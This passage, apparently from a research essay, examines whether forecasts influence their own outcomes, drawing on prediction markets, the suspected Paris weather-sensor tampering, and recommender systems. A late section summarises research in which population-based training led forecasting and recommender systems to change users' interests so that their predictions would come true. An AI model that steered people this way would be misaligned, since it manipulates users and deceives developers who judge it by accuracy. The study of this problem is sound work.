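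Beating the best public forecast is therefore not evidence of influence, and the same caution applies to elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares markets with two poll-based models in the last month before the 2024 US presidential election. The exchanges without tight betting limits gave Donald Trump an average chance of 57% to 60%, and the models gave him 50% to 51%. Kalshi scored better than both models in all seven of the states compared. But state results tend to move together, so the seven results amount to little more than one observation. Because Trump won, a steady forecast of 58% scores 0.18 and one of 50.5% scores 0.25. Had he lost, they would have scored 0.34 and 0.26, and the models would have looked better.

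### How accuracy varies between categories

For a comparison over many events, Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le measured calibration by fitting a line:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). When a is close to zero, prices are calibrated if the slope b is 1, too close to 50% if b is above 1, and too extreme if b is below 1. The table gives Le's results for Kalshi.

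| Category | Slope 3–6 hours before closing | Slope 2–7 days before closing | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.32 | 1.83 | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.147 |
| Sports | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.185 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Finance | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.083 |
| Entertainment | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.160 | 0.001 | 0.087 |
| Weather | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.172 | 0.000 | 0.057 |

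If we ignore a, political contracts priced at 70 cents a few days before closing win about 83% of the time, while weather contracts priced at 80 cents a few hours before closing win about 73%.

Political prices have a lower Brier score than weather prices and more than twice the resolution. Self-fulfilling forecasts would produce this pattern, but it could easily arise without any influence, because many political races have an obvious winner weeks ahead, whereas weather contracts divide a narrow spread of temperatures into ranges of a degree or two. Base rates don't explain the difference, since the figures imply an uncertainty term of 0.24 for politics and 0.23 for weather.

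Prices in the temperature markets used as controls can also be biased. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examines bets on the daily high in ten cities. Six hours before the day's peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. Cheap contracts were overpriced by less than one point, even two days ahead, when their error was near its largest. If a tester used the late favourites as the benchmark, ordinary political forecasts would look about ten points better than they should.

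*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) classes markets on company announcements as "single-name" markets, which depend on one person or organisation. Many of these are "mention" markets, where people bet on whether someone will say a particular word. Bartlett and O'Hara compared the price of a "yes" with how often the answer was yes, excluding the last fifth of each market's duration. By this measure, the markets that one person could most easily affect were the least accurate. "Yes" was overpriced by 4.5 percentage points in single-name markets, compared with 1.1 in politics, 1.0 in weather and 0.2 in a group of markets on share indices, cryptocurrencies and economic statistics.

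Politics looks much better here than in Le's results because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If contracts priced at 20 cents win 10% of the time and contracts priced at 80 cents win 90% of the time, the average gap is zero, even though each price is off by 10 cents.

### Whether influence explains the differences

Self-fulfilling odds could leave political prices too close to 50%. Suppose a price of 70 cents attracts donors and volunteers, who raise the candidate's real chance to 83%. If traders fail to allow for this, the market will look underconfident. But traders who noticed the effect would buy until the price matched the candidate's chance of winning at that price. The price would then be a self-consistent forecast, and a calibration check would not detect the influence. Underconfidence is therefore a sign of influence only if traders keep overlooking the effect, and it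 has several simpler explanations.

The first is the horizon. In Bartlett and O'Hara's data, the median weather market stays open for 39 hours and the median political market for 927. Le found that prices in general are closer to 50% when the outcome is further off, with an average slope of 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. The horizon can't fully explain the difference, because political prices are also more compressed than weather prices at the same horizon. Between 24 and 48 hours before closing, the slope is 1.52 for politics and 0.97 for weather.

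Thin trading may matter more for weather. Bartlett and O'Hara found that bets on the losing side moved weather prices about four times as much in the least active third of markets as in the most active third. In political markets on Kalshi, larger trades went with worse calibration. The calibration slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. Le found no robust sign of this pattern on Polymarket, and suggests that strongly opposed beliefs may keep political prices near the middle.

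Fees can also distort prices. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan uses a theoretical model to show that fees alone produce a form of favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely events give worse returns than bets on likely ones. But Le estimates that Kalshi's average fee is about 1.2 cents per contract in politics and 1.3 in sports, so fees can't explain why those two categories differ.

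Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found a longshot bias in data on more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. The size of the bias in each category depends on how returns are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, calculated the return on Polymarket contracts that cost less than 10 cents. In weather, these contracts lost 25% when every market had equal weight and gained 25% when every dollar had equal weight. In politics, they lost 16% by the first method and 46% by the second. A tester could therefore find that longshots do worse in weather than in politics, or better, depending on the weighting, which has nothing to do with influence.

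Finally, the political data contain fewer independent events than trades. Le's estimate for trade size in politics rests on about 850 events, and roughly half of the variation in slopes across all categories, horizons and trade sizes is statistical noise. Some of the most compressed prices were on Electoral College contracts. Kalshi began listing election contracts in October 2024 and Le's data end in 2025, so most of those contracts must concern a single election.

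Together, these studies give no good reason to think that influence causes the gaps between categories. They also don't rule it out, since any of the other possible causes could mask a modest effect. Better evidence comes from cases where people can see what changed the outcome.

### Traders and insiders who act on the outcome

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), people had bet about $84,000 on which words would come up. DL News reported that Armstrong told the audience he had been "tracking the prediction market" during the call. He could decide which bets won by saying the words, whether or not he had placed any bets himself.

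The effect of such a stunt on the market's record depends on who trades beforehand. Suppose the contract on "Web3" trades at 20 cents until Armstrong says the word. The market's Brier score is then 0.64, which is poor. If a friend who knows of the plan first buys enough contracts to push the price up to 95 cents, the score is 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. A search for unusually accurate forecasts would detect the stunt only in the second case.

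Exchanges have rules against people betting on events they can affect. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi fined Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for Congress in North Carolina, and suspended her for three years because she traded on her own race. Candidates in general could easily lose on purpose, though they can't guarantee a win.

How much one person can influence the outcome varies a great deal between markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective sorts political markets by whether an electorate, an individual or a group such as a military command decides the outcome. Markets on what politicians will say make up 36% of Polymarket's political markets but only 1% of the money wagered on politics. Elections account for 54% of the money, and changing the outcome of most elections would take far more than one person's remarks.

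Wildfires are a harder case because people can start them, yet a tester might group them with rain and wind as control outcomes. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) describes bets on how many acres the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 would burn, which places they would reach and when firefighters would contain them. Stocktonia (2026) reports that bets on one of these, the Eaton fire, totaled more than $1.2 million. It also reports that in August 2026 nine US senators wrote to the regulator, citing state and local fire officials who fear that someone might commit arson to win a bet.

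In an OPB interview (2026), Mohr pointed out that people can partly control a fire as well as start one, which also makes inside information possible. *The Ethics of Prediction Markets and Wildfires* (Druhot, 2026) quotes someone who promised to "hire some firefighters to manipulate the market" next time, though that may well have been a joke. These concerns are about an incentive and are not evidence that bettors have set fires. But because people can influence burned acreage, a tester should not use it as a control outcome. Temperature is safer, although suspected tampering with a sensor at a Paris airport suggests that even temperature readings can be influenced.

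### Odds that change what voters do

Odds can also affect an outcome when nobody is trying to win a bet. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2019) studied the probability forecasts that news organisations build from polls, which resemble market odds. In their experiments, such forecasts made people more certain of who would win, confused many of them and lowered turnout. In survey data from the 2016 US presidential election, they found that Democrats and independents were unusually confident of a decisive result, and that people with that confidence were less likely to say they had voted.

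The experiments are stronger evidence than the survey, which can't show the direction of causation. People who had already decided to stay home might have told themselves that the race was over. Westwood and colleagues ask whether forecasts contributed to Trump's victory. Lower turnout changes a result only if one side loses more votes than the other, and they do find that this kind of coverage affects the leading candidate more.

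A commenter on the statistics blog post *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021) argues that the effect of polls depends on the type of election. In a primary with many similar candidates, voters may use polls to decide whom to support. In a general election between two parties, most people already know which side they are on, so there is less for a poll to change. Another comment criticizes a machine-learning paper for citing Westwood and colleagues in support of the stronger claim that forecasts influence the final result.

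Such an effect would be hard to find in market prices. Suppose a candidate would win 51% of the vote if nobody published any odds, and that the odds persuade one in a hundred of the candidate's supporters to stay at home. The expected lead falls from 2 percentage points to about 1.5. If the usual error in forecasting the lead is 4 points, the chance of winning drops from 69% to 65%. Even if traders ignored the effect and left the price at 69 cents, a tester would need more than 800 independent elections to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If traders allowed for it, the price would fall to 65 cents and match the candidate's chance of winning, so the tester would find no discrepancy even though the effect could still decide a close race.

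### Knowing the outcome and causing it

Insider knowledge further complicates the comparison. Bartlett and O'Hara recount a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl in February 2026, in which 888,006 contracts traded in a week. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bet on this information. The price of "yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos did not attend. The students had inside information but did not affect the outcome. Prices could have moved the same way if a celebrity had bet on staying at home and then stayed at home in order to win.

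Insider trading and steering would also produce the same scores. Suppose 100 contracts on words in company calls all cost 50 cents, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. If insiders learn the answers to 40 of them and trade until those prices are close to 0 or $1, the score falls to about 0.15. It falls by the same amount if executives make the same trades and then say or avoid those words to win their bets. Neither is normally possible with tomorrow's temperature, so in both cases the tester would see better forecasts on the influenceable outcomes than on the controls.

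Insiders should have made prices in single-name markets more accurate, but "yes" was most overpriced in those markets. Other traders' bets can hide the improvement from insider trading. Bartlett and O'Hara think optimistic bettors lose enough money in single-name markets to cover what other traders lose to insiders.

Bartlett and O'Hara used weather markets as a control. Economists often look for informed trading by measuring how far a price moves when more people buy than sell. By this measure, weather markets seemed to have more informed trading than any other category, even though no one has inside knowledge of tomorrow's high in Chicago. Bartlett and O'Hara therefore separated trading on the side that eventually won from trading on the side that lost. In single-name markets, winning-side trading moved prices about fifteen times as much as losing-side trading. In weather markets, the ratio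 was only about four, and losing-side trading moved prices more than in any other category.

Strongly one-sided trading in weather markets predicted the result poorly. When traders favoured "yes", the answer was yes 40% of the time, and when they favoured "no", it was yes 66% of the time. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute this to weather traders all reacting to the same forecasts and readings, so they buy together and are often wrong together. The control showed that the usual measure gives false alarms. But their improved measure still can't tell an insider from someone who is about to cause the event, because both buy the side that wins.

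The same problem affects the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's most striking result. The Collective examined 66,425 longshot bets, meaning purchases of at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. It found that 14% of them won overall, compared with 52% in markets on military action. Before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, people placed 19 such bets, worth $164,292, on a strike by Saturday, Sunday or Monday, and eight accounts made a combined profit of $1.8 million.

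The Collective accepts that a high success rate isn't proof of insider trading, since the public may simply have underestimated the risk. The bets also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one Saturday strike settled all three of those markets. Even so, in markets that small groups decide, 18% of accounts that made longshot bets won at least nine-tenths of them, compared with 11% in markets that electorates decide. Leaked plans seem a far more likely explanation than officials starting a war to win a bet, but that judgement is based on what we know about governments, not on the prices.

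Comparing events that have a market with similar events that don't could separate insider knowledge from steering. An insider who only knows what a chief executive will say doesn't change how often the executive says it. An exchange could list words for each of 200 company calls and open betting on a random half of the calls. If executives used a listed word in 55 of the calls with betting and 40 of the calls without, the difference would be about two standard errors from zero, and insider knowledge could not explain it. The exchange should randomise whole calls, not single words, since Armstrong read out five words together.

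### Whether traders correct manipulated prices

Someone might also manipulate a price to influence the people who see it, for example by making a candidate look like a winner. The usual defence of these markets is that such manipulation is expensive. Suppose a rich supporter pushes a candidate's price from 50 cents to 60. Traders who still think the chance is 50% will sell at 60 and expect to gain 10 cents per contract. If it takes a million contracts to hold the price there, the supporter can expect to lose $100,000, and the loss grows as more traders hear about the opportunity and sell.

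Kalshi itself argues, according to Fortune, that traders who profit by betting on the correct outcome limit manipulation, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so. The 2024 election offers a little indirect support. PredictIt, an academic exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, had a Brier score of 0.219, closer to the poll-based models than to the other markets. Perhaps the limit stopped confident traders from moving the price far enough. But a market that leaned towards Trump for bad reasons would also have scored well.

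Other evidence suggests that traders can be slow to correct errors. The large exchanges disagreed about Trump's chances, although anyone with accounts on two of them could have bought at the lower price and sold at the higher one. "Yes" contracts in single-name markets have also stayed overpriced, and Bartlett and O'Hara's figures suggest why. Someone who took only the "no" side would have made an average of $661 per market, with a standard deviation of $35,722. Few people will accept that much risk for such a small gain, so a price distorted by a manipulator could also go uncorrected.

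Some traders may make manipulation easier. Polymarket's trades are public, and the Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that people, some using AI bots, look for bets that might come from insiders and copy them. A manipulator could attract followers by trading like an insider.

Kalshi also defends its markets by pointing out that events it prices at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time. DL News quotes a similar argument, that calibration is the right test of accuracy, in an article about researchers who had scored political markets in other ways. But the retrained radiotherapy model was also well calibrated, so good calibration doesn't rule out that a market influences the events it forecasts.

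Whether traders will undo a manipulation depends on the reaction function. If a price of 60 cents raises an election candidate's real chance only from 50% to 51%, selling at 60 is still profitable, so the price should come back down. But suppose the investors in Heitzig's startup example watch a market instead of asking an AI system, and a manipulator pushes the price from 10 cents to just over 80. The chance of success is now higher than the price, so traders correcting the error will buy, and the price will rise to 90 cents.

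## The Paris airport thermometer: a weather outcome that people could change

Temperature prices, which Crosier found more accurate than the best public forecast, are a reliable control only if the thermometers that settle the bets are reliable. In early April 2026, Polymarket settled its bets on the daily high in Paris with a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. The sensor belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service. Twice that month it recorded a sudden rise in temperature in the evening, and a few people who had bet on an unlikely high made a lot of money.

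### What happened in April 2026

On 6 April the temperature averaged about 18°C in the afternoon. Around 7 p.m. the reading rose by about 4°C, then fell back. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report a peak of 22°C in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. But the winning bet in DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* was on 21°C. An account less than a month old staked $735 on it and won nearly $14,000, plus another $2,200 for betting against 18°C.

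The jump on 15 April is better documented. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made a profit of $21,398 by betting $119 that the high would not be 18°C. Those figures imply a price of about half a cent per $1 of payout, so other traders must have thought the high was almost certain to be 18°C. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual stake, and the trader later deleted the account.

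The best evidence of tampering comes from the neighbouring stations. Bubblemaps, an analytics firm, found that no other station in the area recorded the spike. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies data from the airport station for insurers, told DL News the same. A real mass of warm air would probably have reached at least one other thermometer, and the airport station recorded two spikes in nine days. The fall in humidity proves little, because relative humidity falls whenever air warms, regardless of the heat source.

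The bets are weaker evidence on their own. A contract that costs half a cent should win about once in 200 times, and people bet on many cities every day, so a few such wins will happen by luck. The Paris wins look suspicious because they coincided with temperature jumps that no other station recorded.

Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, reported both spikes to Météo-France. Its technicians inspected the station, and it filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data processing system. Its statement cited "physical findings" on an instrument but did not describe them. On 19 April Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. It did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the bets, according to Mealha (2026), in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*

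Nobody has publicly established how the readings came about. Forum users suggested a hair dryer or a lighter. The headline of Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* attributes the hair dryer claim to the agency, but the article says only that police investigated it. Hallali said that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough, but this shows only that the explanation is possible.

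*Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), by the French gambling regulator ANJ, says that the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. ANJ wrote in July that weather sensors "may have been hacked". It had just ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, but for promoting illegal gambling, so the order is not a finding about the sensor. At the end of August, Claims Journal (2026) cited Météo-France as saying that the investigation was still going on. Tampering with the sensor is therefore still only suspected, as is any involvement by the winning bettors.

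### Event, measurement and settlement

If somebody did heat the sensor, the weather over Paris stayed the same and only the record of it changed. But a tester scores forecasts against the record. A control outcome therefore has to pass three tests, because people must be unable to influence:

- the event, such as the temperature of the air
- the measurement, such as the reading on the sensor
- the settlement, meaning the choice of source and the decision that turns a reading into a "yes" or "no"

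Settlement can go wrong even when nobody can change the event any more. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. The strikes were over, but bettors evidently thought the story could affect their winnings. In the Paris case, Mealha notes that Polymarket had sometimes suspended the settlement of disputed bets. If it had done so here and used another station, different people would have won.

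The published forecast may also have contributed to the tampering, if there was any. At a price of half a cent, a $119 bet against 18°C could win more than $21,000. At 50 cents, the same bet could have won only $119. A forecast that an outcome is very unlikely therefore increases the reward for faking it, which could make the forecast self-defeating. An AI advisor's temperature forecasts don't create this reward by themselves, but people may be betting on the same thermometer. A tester should prefer readings that nobody bets on, although these may become harder to find. Kalshi and the commercial forecaster The Weather Company say that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather markets has grown by 500% in a year and is on course for $1.1 billion a year.

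### Which outcomes make good controls

The table ranks seven candidates from best to worst, based on the three tests and on whether the answers are uncertain enough to be informative.

| Outcome | Can people change the event? | Can they change the measurement? | Can they change the settlement? | Is the answer uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of tomorrow's highs across a region | No | Slightly, at one station | Hardly, if the list of stations is fixed | Yes |
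| Large earthquakes worldwide | Hardly | No, many networks record them | Slightly, since agencies revise magnitudes | Yes, but skill adds little |
| Tomorrow's high at one station | No | Yes, within minutes | Yes, if there is only one source | Yes |
| Passes of known asteroids | Rarely | No | Hardly | Hardly |
| Eclipses and planetary positions | No | No | No | No |
| River levels | Yes, where there are dams | Yes, at one gauge | Yes, if there is only one source | Yes |
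| Area burned by a wildfire | Yes | Partly, since it is an estimate | Yes, if estimates differ | Yes |

Eclipses pass all three tests but are almost useless for checking calibration. Suppose an advisor exaggerates, saying 90% when the evidence supports 70%. On eclipses it says 100% and is right every time, just as a careful advisor would be. On elections, the events it rates at 90% happen 70% of the time. A tester who used eclipses as the control might conclude that people were reacting against the election forecasts, when in fact the advisor was overconfident. Temperature questions would have shown the tester this overconfidence. Asking whether clouds will hide an eclipse from a particular town would add uncertainty, but that is a question about weather.

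Asteroids have much the same problem, since astronomers can calculate the paths of known ones well in advance. The number of new asteroids astronomers will find next month is uncertain, but it depends partly on how hard they look. A forecast of an impact might also lead somebody to prevent it, since NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it.

Whether an earthquake will occur is uncertain, and forecasters can do little to improve on the long-run rate. If the tester picks a magnitude that earthquakes worldwide exceed 36 times a year, the chance of at least one in a given week is about 1 − e^(−36/52), or 50%. An honest advisor would say roughly 50% every week and score 0.25. This would show whether the advisor's forecasts reflect its lack of information, but not how well it uses evidence. Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets* mentions bets on a "megaquake"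 by 30 June and on whether 2026 will be the hottest year ever. Both events are almost impossible to influence over such a short time, but each question supplies only one answer.

High Country News contrasts wildfires, which one person can manipulate in minutes, with hurricanes, extreme heat and flooding. The contrast holds for major floods, but a dam operator can raise or lower a river by a few centimetres, which may be enough to change the outcome when the level is close to a question's threshold. Operators may also release water in response to a flood forecast, which is an ordinary case of a forecast influencing an event. For wildfires, the US Forest Service and California's firefighting agency both told High Country News that they don't use prediction markets in their forecasting. The odds are therefore unlikely to redirect firefighters at present, though bettors still have an incentive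 to commit arson.

### How much a few altered readings can hide

A small amount of tampering can matter if the influence being tested for is also small. In the hypothetical trial, the 1,000 control questions, half with a forecast of 0.3 and half with 0.7, gave a Brier score of 0.21. If somebody who wanted the advisor to look good altered 2% of the readings, or 20, so that wrong forecasts seemed right, the score on each of those questions would improve from 0.49 to 0.09. The average would fall by 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, to 0.202.

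A tester who compares the two records directly will now expect the advisor to score 0.008 better on influenceable questions than it would without influence, and so would miss real influence of that size. When forecasts are 0.2 or 0.8, an outcome that changes to agree with the forecast improves the score by 0.60, so 0.008 corresponds to about 13 changed outcomes in 1,000. Twenty false temperature readings could therefore hide 13 companies that missed a debt payment, or avoided missing one, because of the forecast. To hide the whole 0.06 in the hypothetical trial, somebody would have to alter 15% of the control readings.

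Sealing a random half of the forecasts protects well against tampering. If the person altering the readings doesn't know which forecasts are sealed, the published and sealed scores on the control questions will improve about equally, so the gap between them will stay near zero. If that person alters only 2% of the readings for published forecasts, a false gap of 0.008 appears. The tester would need about 8,200 control questions in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Subtracting this gap from the one on influenceable questions would reduce the measured influence from 0.06 to 0.052.

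People who bet on longshots have the opposite interest, because they profit when the forecast is wrong. If they alter 2% of the readings in the same example, the control score rises to 0.218, and the advisor looks better on influenceable questions by comparison, which creates a false alarm. Tampering distorts the score most when forecasts are close to zero. Calibrated forecasts of 1% have an average score of 0.0099, but if 2% of the readings change from "no" to "yes", the score triples to 0.0295. If somebody faked the Paris readings, they contaminated the data in this way and made the market's nearly certain forecast of 18°C look like a bad one.

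### Protecting the readings

The simplest protection is to use several stations. If a question is about the average of 20 stations, a false jump of 5°C at one of them raises the average by at most 0.25°C, which changes the answer only on days when the average is already within 0.25°C of the threshold. The median is safer still, because one false reading, however large, can't move it past the next station's reading. Polymarket replaced one thermometer with another, so a false reading at a single station can still change the answer.

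Checking whether a reading is plausible for the time of year would not have caught the problem. The *Fiche climatologique*, an official climate record for the airport station, gives an average April high of 15.8°C and a record of 28.6°C, so 22°C is warm but unremarkable. The time of day is a better clue, since temperatures usually peak in the afternoon, but it isn't conclusive. Infoclimat's public archive of daily highs and their times shows one at 18:29 UTC at a station about 9 kilometres from the airport's, on a day when nobody has alleged tampering.

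Such archives make it harder to change a reading afterwards. But an archive that copies the airport's reports will also copy a false reading from a heated sensor. To check the sensor, the tester needs a second instrument that someone tampering with the first couldn't easily reach.

A tester might also exclude days when nearby stations disagree. This can bias the control score, because stations also disagree when a front or a storm is passing, and those days are hard to forecast. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 control questions fall on such days and have an average score of 0.35. Excluding them lowers the average score on the rest from 0.21 to about 0.203, almost the same error as the tampering caused. Replacing the suspect reading with the median of its neighbours would be better. If the tester does exclude days, the rule should be written down beforehand, should not depend on the forecasts, and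 should apply equally to published and sealed forecasts.

Kalshi has adopted some of these protections. On 27 August 2026 it announced that The Weather Company would supply the data for settling its weather markets. According to Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, the market on New York's daily high had already switched from the National Weather Service to The Weather Company on 14 August. Claims Journal reports that The Weather Company compares readings with nearby stations and weather model output, and rejects physically implausible values. It also draws on more than 400,000 personal weather stations. The Weather Company says it documents the method behind each value, whether the value comes from one official station or several sources. Kalshi still writes the contracts and decides the results.

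Checking the Paris readings against nearby stations would probably have flagged them. Checking readings against a weather model is riskier, because the model can be wrong on the days when the weather surprises everyone. If the checks remove real surprises, forecasters who rely on similar models will seem more accurate than they are, and the control score will be too good.

The Weather Company also has a commercial interest in the markets. Gil reports that it may earn a fee when its readers follow a link to Kalshi, open an account and trade. This is not evidence of bias, but a tester who uses Kalshi's record should keep their own copy of the official readings and analyse the periods before and after the change of source separately.

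## Recommender systems: predictions of taste that change taste

Unlike tomorrow's weather, what people click on next is easy to change. A recommender system, the software that picks videos, songs or posts for each user, forecasts how likely the user is to click on each item and shows the most likely ones. Its developer then scores it on the clicks that follow. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that recommendations can be self-fulfilling, because people are more likely to watch a video that the platform displays prominently. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect, since drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it up.

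Suppose a user likes two videos equally, and would click on either 12% of the time in the top slot and 4% further down. If the recommender forecasts 12% for the first video and 4% for the second, it puts the first on top, and both forecasts come true. The reverse forecasts would also come true, because the recommender would then put the second video on top.

A better recommender would forecast the chance of a click for a given slot, such as 12% for either video at the top. The user never sees this number, so once the slot is fixed, the forecast can't affect today's click. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the click is forecast-invariant given the placement. But the placement still affects what the user watches, and that may affect what they like next month. A tester therefore has to check for influence on both today's choices and later tastes.

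Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated the effect on choices at Netflix, using data on two million users and about 7,000 titles. They compared a user who gets a recommendation for a title with an average user who doesn't. The first is much more likely to watch it, and they divided the gap into three parts:

- selection (51.3%): the first user was more likely to watch it anyway
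- exposure (6.8%): the effect that a recommendation would have on an average user
- targeting (41.9%): the extra effect on the users Netflix picks

A recommendation triples the average user's chance of watching. If that chance starts at 1 in 1,000, these shares imply that a targeted user's chance is about 16 in 1,000 without the recommendation and 30 in 1,000 with it. The recommendation would then cause nearly half of the viewing that seems to confirm its prediction.

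These figures come from a statistical model that assumes recommendations are as good as random among users and titles with the same recorded characteristics. An experiment in which Netflix changed recommendations at random gives the model some support. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the switching observed in the experiment. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix. The results concern what people watched, and someone can watch a recommended film without their taste changing.

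### How much of a false signal comes true

A recommender's influence is hard to see because its forecasts are usually roughly right. Researchers can see it more easily by giving people a deliberately false signal. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) did this with an online music market where 12,207 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. They let a true popularity ranking of 48 songs develop, then inverted it for some later visitors, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular.

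For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered. A tester who looked only at those songs might wrongly conclude that false forecasts generally correct themselves. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

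*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests how such a recovery can happen. Many people follow the crowd, but some choose what they think is best, and their choices give others a reason to do the same. This could work only for songs that some people still tried despite their low ranking.

The false ranking may not have changed anyone's taste. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed an earlier experiment with 14,000 users of an online music market. They found that popularity affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If a higher ranking raises a song's listeners from 100 to 200 and its downloads from 10 to 20, the ranking has changed what people try, but the proportion of listeners who like the song enough to download it is still 10%.

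Ratings can also affect people's judgements. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social influence bias*. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a news site to start with a false up-vote, a false down-vote or neither. According to MIT News, the next reader was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment with a false up-vote, and these comments' average rating ended up 25% higher.

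*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that false down-votes attracted more down-votes but also more up-votes, for a net effect that was slightly positive and not statistically significant. Up-votes attracted further up-votes when the subject was politics, business, or culture and society, but not when it was economics or IT.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the researchers found little evidence that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter. They found that the same groups of users gave a different proportion of up-votes, so changes of opinion explain at least part of the effect. Perhaps comments differed from songs in this respect because readers could see the score while judging the comment.

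If an advisor's forecasts worked like these votes, forecasts that were too high would partly come true but those that were too low would not, so a tester should analyse the two kinds separately.

### When training rewards changing the users

The researchers did not choose the false votes and rankings to make any forecast come true, so these influenced people without steering them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied whether training could make a system exploit its influence even if the developer rewards only accuracy.

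In ordinary training, called gradient descent, a system makes a prediction, compares it with the outcome, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each adjustment uses only the current error, so the training is "myopic" in that it ignores how a prediction might make later ones easier.

Population-based training adds a second loop. It trains many copies of the system at once and, after a set number of steps called the interval, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. It then randomly changes settings such as the size of each adjustment. This is a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process improves another. The second loop can favor copies that have made their own questions easier.

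Krueger and colleagues devised two simple checks, which they call unit tests. In the first test, the system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and removes all the next round's error on the first. A system fails the test if it predicts the second number less accurately to make the first easier to predict.

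In the second test, the system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. The system is meant to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect.

Systems with ordinary training almost always passed, but those with population-based training often failed, especially with many copies and short intervals. Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward from each action, also failed the second test in three of five runs, without any meta-learning. In those runs the system kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A system that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its estimates can attribute to the current move a reward that the previous move produced.

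Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Whenever the recommender put an article in the top position, the type of user who saw it became more interested in its topic. Users who liked the top article also became more likely to return, and users who didn't became less likely to. Population-based training with 20 copies made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was below that.

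Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the copies between separate sets of users, so a copy that makes its users more predictable loses them to another copy. In the unit tests, this reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training, although with ten copies swapped every round, systems still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the simulated news site, perhaps because the copies all changed their users in similar ways, so swapping made little difference.

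The simulation assumed that articles change users' interests, so it can't show that they do. It shows that a change in training can increase such an effect while the measure of success stays the same. The exploitation is easy to spot in the first unit test, because the system predicts more than 0.5 for a number that averages zero, but on the news site, a developer who looked only at accuracy would see a better recommender.

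### Experiments on real feeds

Recent field experiments have tested whether feeds affect real users, and one shows that learning can easily be mistaken for influence on tastes. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For about a week in 2022, the app promoted videos in which 28 celebrities reminded viewers to sleep. The recommender gave these videos a higher score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a day's feed.

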